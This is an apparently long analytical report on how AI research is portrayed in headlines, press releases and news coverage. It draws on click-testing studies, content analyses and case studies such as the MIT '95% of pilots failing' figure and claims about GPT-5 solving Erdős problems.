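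The researchers could not check how far this explains their figure, because they had only totals for groups of users. Social Science One, the programme that gave academics access to the data, says it added random noise so that nobody could link a click or share to a particular person. This noise can shrink or exaggerate a result, or reverse its direction, unless researchers correct for it.

Someone who shares a link without clicking on it may still have read the article. They may have found it on the publisher's own site or, as Dolan notes, be resharing something familiar. Someone can also click on a link and close the page after two seconds without reading the article.

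Group totals are even harder to interpret when the groups see different content. Fact-checkers had rated 2,969 of the links false, and people shared these more than 41 million times without clicking, according to Penn State, Sundar's university. Conservative users accounted for about 77% of those shares and liberal users for about 14%. But between 76% and 82% of the false links came from conservative news sites, and users tended to share content that matched their politics. The totals can't show whether a conservative and a liberal would behave differently if each saw a false story that suited their politics equally well.

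Even with these reservations, the 75% figure suggests that many people share links after seeing only the headline and the short description below it. The laboratory results for people who see only a headline are therefore more relevant to social media than the results for people who read the whole article. This is also why Sundar has suggested that platforms ask people to confirm they have read an article before they share it.

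### Do negative stories spread further?

The evidence on how framing affects clicks and shares is mixed. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) studied 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and the *New York Post*, and the posts that linked to them. Negative articles received 91% more shares overall, 98% more on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter (now X).

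These figures are much larger than Upworthy's 2.3%, but Upworthy compared different headlines for the same story, whereas Watson and colleagues compared different stories. They adjusted for features such as topic, but a negative article may still report a more important event than a positive one. People may share news of a deadly accident more often than news of a new museum, but that doesn't mean a gloomier headline would help the museum story spread.

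Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, found nearly the opposite on Facebook. Across about 6.1 million posts by 97 news organisations in the United States and five European countries, negative posts drew about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no significant difference in shares.

Talaga and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier work mainly to the choice of outlets. The effect of negativity varied in both size and direction across the 97 outlets they studied, so a study of four could easily produce a different result. The methods also differed. Watson and colleagues counted posts by anyone who linked to an article, while Talaga and colleagues counted responses to posts on the outlets' own pages. Negative stories might do better when readers choose what to post than when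 outlets do.

Clicks and shares can also depend on different emotions. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private, while sharing is public and affects how other people see the sharer. They suggest that fear and anger may influence sharing more than clicking. If so, a frightening headline about AI could get fewer clicks and still spread widely, mostly among people who hadn't opened the article.

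### Editors' incentives and readers' beliefs

The newsrooms that Hagar and Diakopoulos studied all tested headlines to bring more traffic to stories. Most of the people they interviewed disliked clickbait, and editors could veto a headline they considered inaccurate. But the interviewees gave little thought to how different headlines framed a story, and treated every version in a test as a fair account of it. One interviewee said that some reporters wrote clickbait to win the tests, because the winners got a boost on the site.

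The 100% and 70% headlines about GPT-6.2 Astra would both pass an editor's check for accuracy. If the newsroom then tested them and automatically published the winner, the impression most readers got would depend on which headline drew more clicks.

The interviews date from 2018 and cover only a few newsrooms, but researchers have seen signs of the same pressure on a larger scale. The Max Planck Society's *Journalism* summarises a study of around 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. The researchers argue that being able to count clicks on each headline has changed how journalists word them.

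The pressure to win clicks has limits. Matias and colleagues found that Upworthy's editors did not always publish the package that performed best. Facebook also changed its ranking system in 2016 to make headlines in Upworthy's style less visible, so a style that had earned clicks could later reduce a publisher's traffic.

None of these tests or platform records measured what readers came to believe. At Upworthy's average click-through rate of 1.39%, about 986 of every 1,000 impressions ended without a click. Some of those visitors never noticed the headline, because Upworthy sometimes placed it at the bottom of the page. Others read it and may have formed a new belief about the subject.

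Adding one negative word to a headline brings only about 350 extra clicks per million impressions. Those clicks could leave the public better informed, because more people reach the article and its caveats. But if the new wording is also more misleading, it could easily do more harm through the roughly 985,000 impressions that still end without a click. Publishers could test this by asking a random sample of visitors a factual question about the story, whether or not they had clicked on it.

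## How AI research is described in press releases and news

Headline tests measure which wording readers click on, but not how often newsrooms publish each kind. Researchers measure that with content analysis, in which they gather a large sample of texts and sort them into categories by fixed rules. The most careful content analyses of exaggeration cover health research, and they found that much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, before journalists wrote their stories.

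### Exaggeration in health press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal papers behind them and 668 news stories. Coders rated the strength of the claims in each. Their seven-point scale for causal claims ranked "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranked below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher than the paper's.

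*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with 348 press releases from the same universities.

| Kind of exaggeration | Years | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
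| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Claims about people from non-human studies | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

Journalists add some exaggeration themselves, but more often they repeat it from press releases. The 2011 figures imply that roughly seven in ten news stories with an exaggerated causal claim followed a press release that already had one.

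The link for advice disappeared in the replication, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was the reason. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer added a warning not to eat too much, coders would have counted the warning as exaggerated advice. Coders using the scale for causal claims may also have counted some exaggerations that make no difference to what readers understand, since later work found that readers don't consistently distinguish "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with".

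Neither study can prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because a scientist who overstates a result to the press office may also overstate it to reporters. Trials that altered press releases test for causation more directly.

Press officers may exaggerate because they expect more coverage, but the evidence that exaggeration brings more coverage is weak. In the 2011 sample, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. In the replication, the figures were 57% and 56%. A Dutch study of 129 press releases found that exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news, though the true advantage could have been close to zero. Universities can change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic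 study of health news*, reported a fall in exaggerated causal claims after the original research came out.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of AI papers. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) argues that AI researchers help create hype about their own field, but does not measure how often. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes software for detecting exaggeration, but its test material is again health press releases.

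Interviews in human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field, suggest similar problems there. In *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), researchers describe journalists picking some statements from a careful press release and ignoring others. One university's press release wrongly named the US Department of Defense as a project's funder. The university retracted the error, but a reporter repeated it even after the press office told him it was false, and the story ran internationally for days.

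Sumner's method would also be difficult to apply to AI because it compares each press release with a paper. Companies often announce a model without a peer-reviewed paper, so researchers would need another baseline, such as ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra.

### Human-like wording in papers and headlines

The closest thing to a paper-to-news comparison for computing research concerns anthropomorphic language, or wording that gives an AI system human capacities such as thinking, wanting or lying. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured it automatically, using the fact that English speakers normally call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". Their method works as follows (the probabilities here are invented):

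1. Take a sentence that mentions a system, such as "The model struggles with long questions", and replace the system with a blank: "___ struggles with long questions".
2. Use a language model trained to fill in missing words to calculate how likely each pronoun is in the blank. Suppose human pronouns have a total probability of 6% and non-human ones 2%.
3. Divide the human probability by the non-human one and take the natural logarithm. The ratio here is 3, so the score is about 1.1.
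4. Average the scores of all such sentences in the text.

The score for a sentence is ln(*P*human / *P*non-human). Zero means the two readings are equally likely, and a negative score means the non-human reading is more likely. "The model's performance is poor on long questions" would probably score lower than the sentence about struggling, although both describe the same weakness.

To check the method, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were more likely to have above-average scores.

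Cheng and colleagues then scored the abstracts of 601,964 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023 for human-like wording, along with 13,719 news headlines and their opening lines from articles that cited some of those papers. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, even when compared only with papers that had made the news, so journalists weren't simply choosing the papers with the most human-like wording. Verbs typical of high-scoring news sentences included "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that even an ordinary verb like "says" can lead readers to treat a chatbot as a speaker who means something.

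But journalists did not introduce this language. Scores for papers rose over the period, while headline scores showed no clear trend. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applies a modified version of the measure to more recent abstracts. Among papers about large language models, the share with at least one sentence that leaned towards the human reading rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

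AnthroScore measures how a sentence treats a system grammatically, which can differ from what the sentence says about it. For example, a sentence that begins "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes" scores high, while one that says AI models can mimic human cognition scores low. Journalists' plainer style may also explain part of the gap between headlines and abstracts, since high-scoring sentences tend to be more conversational.

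Most sentences about computer systems are not anthropomorphic. The average score in a random sample was −3.28, so for the typical sentence the non-human reading was about 27 times as likely as the human one. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a later analysis of 18,032 articles from 15 English-language outlets, found that mind-like descriptions were present but not dominant, and varied more between outlets than between regions.

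### Is AI coverage alarmist?

Critics often complain that AI news is alarmist. Columbia Journalism Review lists several examples, including one that introduced ChatGPT as "the scarily intelligent robot who can do your job better than you". Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars, who felt that stories about AI alternated between presenting it as a threat and as a cure-all. The researchers acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about the stories rather than the stories themselves.

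Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, analysed 671 headlines about AI that British news outlets published between January and May 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They developed themes as they read, so the results depend a good deal on their judgement. They put 37% of the headlines under "impending danger", 26% under explanation, 13% under positive capabilities and 11% under negative capabilities, such as errors and misuse. The rest were mostly jokes, journalists' experiments with chatbots or headlines that were hard to classify.

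The danger theme is broad, however, and includes both "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" and a headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Its share varied by outlet, from 29% at the *Daily Mail* to 50% at the *Daily Star*.

Much other research finds a more favourable tone. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive evaluations of AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) found a mainly positive tone in mainstream coverage of generative AI and more alarm in unverified sources.

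*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, with high agreement in a test sample. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor complaints that AI had fallen short, but the complaints were more common than the promises. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

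That modest lead for benefits depends heavily on the *Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits dominated in 58% of its articles, compared with 38% at the *Times* and 29% at the *Post*. If the three newspapers were weighted equally, benefits would lead costs by only 42% to 40%.

Tone also varied with who was quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product, but in 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Reporters may choose their sources to suit the story, so this doesn't prove that the sources determined the tone.

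*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles from outlets in 27 countries, covering January 2022 to October 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles (38%) that reported actual or possible harms from AI and to sort those harms into categories. About 51% of these articles covered societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 33% covered legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7% of those articles, or less than 3% of the full collection.

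These shares are approximate. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on 1,060 harms that people had already sorted, it put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They therefore reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the harms that belonged there.

The choice of categories also matters. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later study of six countries, used a different list, and GPT-4o matched the human coders much more closely. But one category combined extinction with everyday failures such as weak chatbot safeguards, and it appeared in 20% of the American articles about harms. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about the everyday failures, and right-leaning outlets more about catastrophe. Treating the 20% as the share of articles about catastrophe would badly overestimate that share.

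### How the average can be positive and the impression alarming

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods and texts. Roe and Perkins read only headlines, while Vicsek and colleagues read whole articles from the year before ChatGPT. Warnings seem to have become more common after ChatGPT's release, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which also found more references to unspecified "AI risks".

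Counting stories gives each one the same weight, however many people read it. Suppose newspapers publish 100 AI stories in a month, of which 60 are positive, 30 neutral and 10 alarming. If each alarming story has 20,000 readers and each of the others has 1,000, the alarming ones account for 200,000 of the 290,000 readings, or 69%. Both a content analyst who called the coverage positive on average and critics who said that most of what people read was alarming would be correct.

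News attention to computing research is uneven, since only 1.4% of the papers in Cheng and colleagues' collection had any English-language news headline in their data. But no content analysis of AI news seems to have weighted stories by readership, so it is unclear whether alarming stories reach the largest audiences. They may not, because fear words lowered clicks at Upworthy and the evidence on whether negative stories spread further is mixed.

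Rare stories can add up even if they get no extra attention. A person who sees ten AI stories a week sees about 520 a year. If just under 3% of them concern existential risk, as in the 27-country collection, that makes about 14 a year, or more than one a month. This is probably enough to make that person think newspapers often warn of human extinction.

Coverage also uses frames that don't fit on a scale from positive to negative. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023. The researchers found that journalists tended to treat AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. An optimist or a pessimist could write that way, and readers might conclude there is little point in trying to stop or slow AI.

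Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for such frames on a much larger scale, using topic models, which group texts with related language, to analyse millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. They then read the most typical texts in each group and discussed the topics in 57 interviews with AI professionals. They identified three debates: whether developers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from scale, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down development. These findings describe the arguments, not how common each one is.

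### Accuracy and effect

Calling a story alarmist implies that it exaggerates AI's danger, which counting frames cannot establish. Roe and Perkins considered talk of imminent destruction inaccurate, but they reached that view separately from their count, which only sorted headlines by theme. One of their "impending danger" headlines reported that OpenAI's chief executive had told US senators AI could cause "significant harm". That headline could accurately describe the testimony whether or not the warning was justified. If AI is very dangerous, 37% might even be too small a share for "impending danger" headlines.

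How often a frame appears in the news does not show how it affects readers. Vicsek and colleagues note that people rarely adopt a news frame wholesale, and that their education, values and experience of the subject all affect how they respond. Yet the press release about their study, Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future as much as the technology itself* (2026), says the research shows that media framing strongly influences expectations about AI. That idea comes from the theory behind the study. The researchers coded 208 newspaper articles and did not measure anyone's expectations.

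## Cases in which headlines and AI findings diverged

Content analyses measure how often claims become stronger between the original research and the news coverage. Tracing a single finding from its source to the headlines can show which words changed and who changed them. But the best-known cases drew attention because they are striking, so they don't show how common such errors are. In some of these cases, headlines made AI seem more powerful or harmful than the evidence did, and in others they made it seem weaker.

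### Ten minutes of AI help with fractions

On 9 October 2026, the University of California, Berkeley issued a press release headlined "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". The study behind it, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), describes three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States.

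Two of the experiments used fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The researchers randomly gave about half the participants an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5. It already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

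These were the results on the last three problems:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point gap in the original fractions experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could solve that many by copying. The exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, which probably left the control group better at math than the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they screened people before anyone had the assistant, and the gap shrank to six points, or about one extra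 problem solved for every six people.

Berkeley's headline was about persistence, and the closest measure of that is how often people skipped. In the repeat experiment, which was the largest, chance could easily explain the difference in skipping. The difference was clearer in the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip.

The study by Liu and colleagues is fair evidence that people do somewhat worse just after losing AI help. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and wrote that they did not know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Berkeley's headline exaggerated the finding by suggesting lasting damage.

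The biologist Carl Bergstrom made a similar criticism. Cutts (2026) reports in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* that Bergstrom compared the study to asking people to dig holes, giving some of them shovels and others trowels, and taking the shovels away halfway through. The people who lost their shovels might slow down, but that wouldn't mean they had lost the ability to dig.

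The comparison doesn't account for practice, though. The control group had just worked through the earlier problems unaided, while 61% of the AI group in the repeated experiment said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose how to use the assistant, so this gap may partly reflect differences that already existed between them. But having had less practice could explain much of the result, even if using the assistant didn't harm anyone's abilities.

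Other headlines had gone further months earlier. In April, Euronews published Desmarais (2026), *Using AI for basic tasks damages a person's intellect*. In May, Carnegie Mellon University, where Liu is a doctoral student, published Cramer (2026), *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*. The researchers had measured only answers to a few questions, not intellect or brains. In *From Wired*, forum user highplainsdem (2026) listed Gizmodo's "10 Minutes With AI Can Fry Your Brain" among the new headlines and remarked that the paper's own title was much less likely to grab attention. The Decoder's headline kept an important condition, "as an answer machine."

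Other studies suggest that how much AI use harms learning depends on the task and on how people use the tool. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites a trial that involved almost a thousand students in high school. Those who could use a GPT-4 tutor without limits got 48% higher grades in practice, but once they had lost the tutor, they did 17% worse on the exam than the control group. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), people who had programmed without AI remembered more than those who had used it (53% versus 41%), and the gap was just as large 48 hours later.

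But *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found no significant difference in exam scores after students had used AI for homework on mathematical proofs. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve with or without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse afterwards without it. Unlike Liu's participants, they could earn more for good answers. Their follow-up questions were also about the problem they had just solved, so the assistant may have helped them understand it. AI may do lasting harm in some settings, but performance on three problems straight after a short session is poor evidence of it.

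### A 10% chance of extinction

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), then wrote on X that there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

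The headlines all gave the same number but differed in how much context they included. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* went on to give the ten-year limit and attribute the estimate to an Anthropic safety researcher. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omitted the time limit, so readers could not tell whether the estimate covered ten years or a hundred. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, for Fox Business, included the ten-year limit. But the page's separate title, which search engines often display, began "Senior Anthropic official admits", implying that Hubinger was confirming a fact when he was giving a personal estimate.

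*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the words "more than" before "10%". The page's summary added that current risks are low and that the 10% applies to a future without proper safeguards. The overall chance therefore also depends on whether safeguards are adopted. If the chance of extinction is 10% without safeguards and close to zero with them, and there is a 50% chance that the world adopts them, the overall chance is about 5%.

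The worst distortion came from a minor site, Auton AI News. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline, although the article attributed the estimate to Hubinger and gave the period as a decade. That decade runs until September 2036, so if the risk were the same every year, less than half of it would fall before the end of 2030.

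Some critics considered the whole story hype. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) calls it "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power. Jones complains that journalists repeated round numbers and seldom asked for evidence, and that such claims hide everyday harms like copyright theft and bias. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) argues that doomsday talk helps companies overstate what their software can do, and points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

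Jones's complaint about the reporting is fair, because readers needed to know how Hubinger arrived at 10% and whether other experts agreed. But Bode describes the coverage as claiming that AI had become as aware as a person and was about to wipe out humanity, which is a much stronger claim than Hubinger made. Someone who puts the chance of extinction a little above 10% still thinks survival is far more likely. Coxon's short time at the company is also irrelevant to the 10% estimate, which was Hubinger's.

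There is a good argument for reporting such an estimate even if nobody can check it. When the head of alignment research at a leading AI company thinks AI has a more than one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, that is news about the people building it, and voters may want to know it even if the estimate is far too high. A company could benefit from a fear that is also justified, so the charge of self-promotion doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Chen reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people), which a company would be unlikely to advertise.

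Later events have not shown who was right, and may never. Humanity's survival to 2036 would fit a 10% risk estimate almost as well as a 0.1% estimate. Jones notes that earlier warnings have not come true, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast in which survival was always the more likely outcome.

### Apple's puzzles and the claim that AI cannot reason

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a study Apple researchers released in June 2025, compared standard models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers tested both on puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, such as discs in the Tower of Hanoi. On easy puzzles, the standard models did about as well as the reasoning models or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Both kinds scored zero on the hardest puzzles.

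"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, found that several reasoning models failed on puzzles above a certain complexity. Headlines and posts turned this finding into the claim that AI cannot reason. That claim leaves out the puzzles of medium complexity, where reasoning helped, and treats the limits of a few models in early 2025 as limits of AI in general. However, the word "illusion" in the paper's title encouraged this reading.

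The test also had problems. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. A model that has to list every move can reach its output limit even if it has the right method. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised this objection and pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve. It concluded that Apple's results did not support claims about fundamental limits on reasoning.

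According to Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, a man who was not a researcher submitted this rebuttal as a joke, with Anthropic's Claude as its main author. Its objections have merit but don't refute the whole study, because lack of space affects only very long answers and some of the puzzles were solvable.

Results from later models are stronger evidence against the headline. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer an unfamiliar rule. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% (Chollet et al., 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize.

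A reader who took "AI cannot reason" to mean that AI would keep failing at hard, unfamiliar problems was badly wrong within 18 months. Some people would still deny that such a model really reasons, but they may mean that its internal workings are unlike human thought. Someone can believe that and still have an accurate view of what the model can do.

### What the 95% counted

In August 2025, Fortune ran the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing" (Estrada, 2025). The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. The report's summary gave 95% as the share of organisations "getting zero return" on generative AI. Another passage, quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), described 5% of integrated pilots as "extracting millions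 in value" and the vast majority as having "no measurable P&L impact" (profit and loss). RCPmag's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) then applied the figure to investments.

The share of pilots that bring no return is different from the share of companies that get no return. If a company runs ten pilots and one makes money, 90% of its pilots have brought no return, but the company has still had a return.

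A pilot with no measurable effect on profit has not necessarily failed. Suppose a tool saves each of a firm's lawyers an hour a week. The firm might use the time to do more careful work, or might not have tried to measure the effect, and its accounts would look the same. Some pilots may also have been too new to affect profits.

It is also unclear how many of the organisations had tried this kind of tool. A blog post about the report, *State of AI in Business 2025* (2025), says that 40% had deployed AI tools and 5% had integrated them into their work at scale. On those figures, one in eight of the organisations that deployed AI had integrated it at scale, and the 60% that had not deployed it had no deployment that could fail. But Cambria Private Capital's *Crossing the GenAI Divide* links the 40% to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the two percentages may not describe the same tools.

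The sample was also small. MIT NANDA drew on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three. If three organisations in a random sample of 52 had succeeded, the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 16%, and people who agree to be interviewed are seldom a random sample. Not Ltd's *MIT report* gives a different sample, of 150 interviews with executives and data from 350 employees.

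The headline was still partly true, because many companies were struggling to profit from AI. A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37% of companies reported at least some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Reporting some effect is a much lower bar than millions in value, so this finding doesn't refute the 5% figure. But it suggests that "95% are failing" gave readers too bleak a picture.

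### Ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,000 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, claims about GPT-5's work on these problems grew as people at OpenAI and others posted about it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that an early post credited GPT-5 with dealing with problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". The mathematician Mark Sellke followed with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

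Sellke's wording was accurate, because "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil's was false, because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. "Found solutions" could mean finding them in existing papers, but "previously unsolved" meant that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025), and Weil deleted it. By then, according to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers had repeated the claim.

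Some commentary then went too far the other way. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) treated the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". But an executive's careless post is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving. Olson also wrote that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own, but by Bloom's account it had supplied references and Weil had presented them as new solutions.

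In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) describes how a startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a central question in optimisation. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (Huiberts, 2026) reports that the disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by an internal model, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem.

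These proofs don't make Weil's post true, since it was about what GPT-5 had done in October 2025. Readers who believed it were wrong about GPT-5, but they probably expected more of AI in 2026 than people who read only Olson's column, and those higher expectations turned out to be more accurate.

### Who changed the wording

The Berkeley headline led to an argument over who was to blame. Rachit Dubey, one of Liu's co-authors, posted that the press was "really misrepresenting our study" and that the researchers had never advocated such language. Bergstrom replied that it was "ABSOLUTELY the author's fault" when a university press office misrepresents their work. He argued that researchers can check and correct a university's press release, even though a newspaper may not let them check a story. Cutts agrees that scientists have considerable control over press releases and far less over the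 news.

The paper supports Bergstrom more than Dubey. Its abstract mentions the ten minutes, and its introduction describes the capacity to persist at difficult tasks, then suggests that "AI assistance erodes precisely these capacities". The press office could have taken its headline's verb from that sentence. According to Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*, Dubey had also told a reporter in the spring that rapid use of AI in education could produce a "generation of learners and people who will not know what they're capable of". The researchers included caveats about short exposure and immediate testing, but put them near the end of the paper.

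The sources of the other claims also supplied some of the strongest wording. Apple's researchers used the word "illusion", MIT NANDA wrote "zero return", and Weil worked for the company whose model he was praising. Studies of health news similarly found that much of the exaggeration was already in the press release. Journalists added other distortions, such as "intellect" at Euronews and "failing" at Fortune. The clearest case of errors introduced after the original statement is Hubinger's estimate, where editors dropped the time limit or attributed the number to the wrong person.

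Disowning a headline may also do little to stop its claim from spreading. On 26 October, two weeks after Dubey's complaint, Live Science published *10 minutes is all it takes*, whose full headline said that AI assistance could "erode your motivation" in that time. The paper's introduction supported that wording, but its results and limitations gave reasons to doubt it.

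## Survey experiments on AI news

Survey experiments randomly give people different texts, which tests the effect of wording on beliefs more directly than comparing headlines with their sources. Most of these experiments used a paragraph or a whole article rather than a headline, so the effects they found may be larger than the effects on people who scroll past AI news without reading it.

### Headlines about catastrophe

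*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of the experiments on AI headlines. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered studies with 10,800 people from the survey platform Prolific, mostly in the United States. One group read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms, and another about its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

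Participants outside the control group each saw five headlines with leads, the opening lines of a story. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and leads in the style of *The New York Times* so the sets would differ in content but not in tone or political slant. The rewriting makes the comparison cleaner but removes much of the exaggeration and teasing that real headlines contain.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and its impact if it happened. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings, compared with no headlines.

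| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

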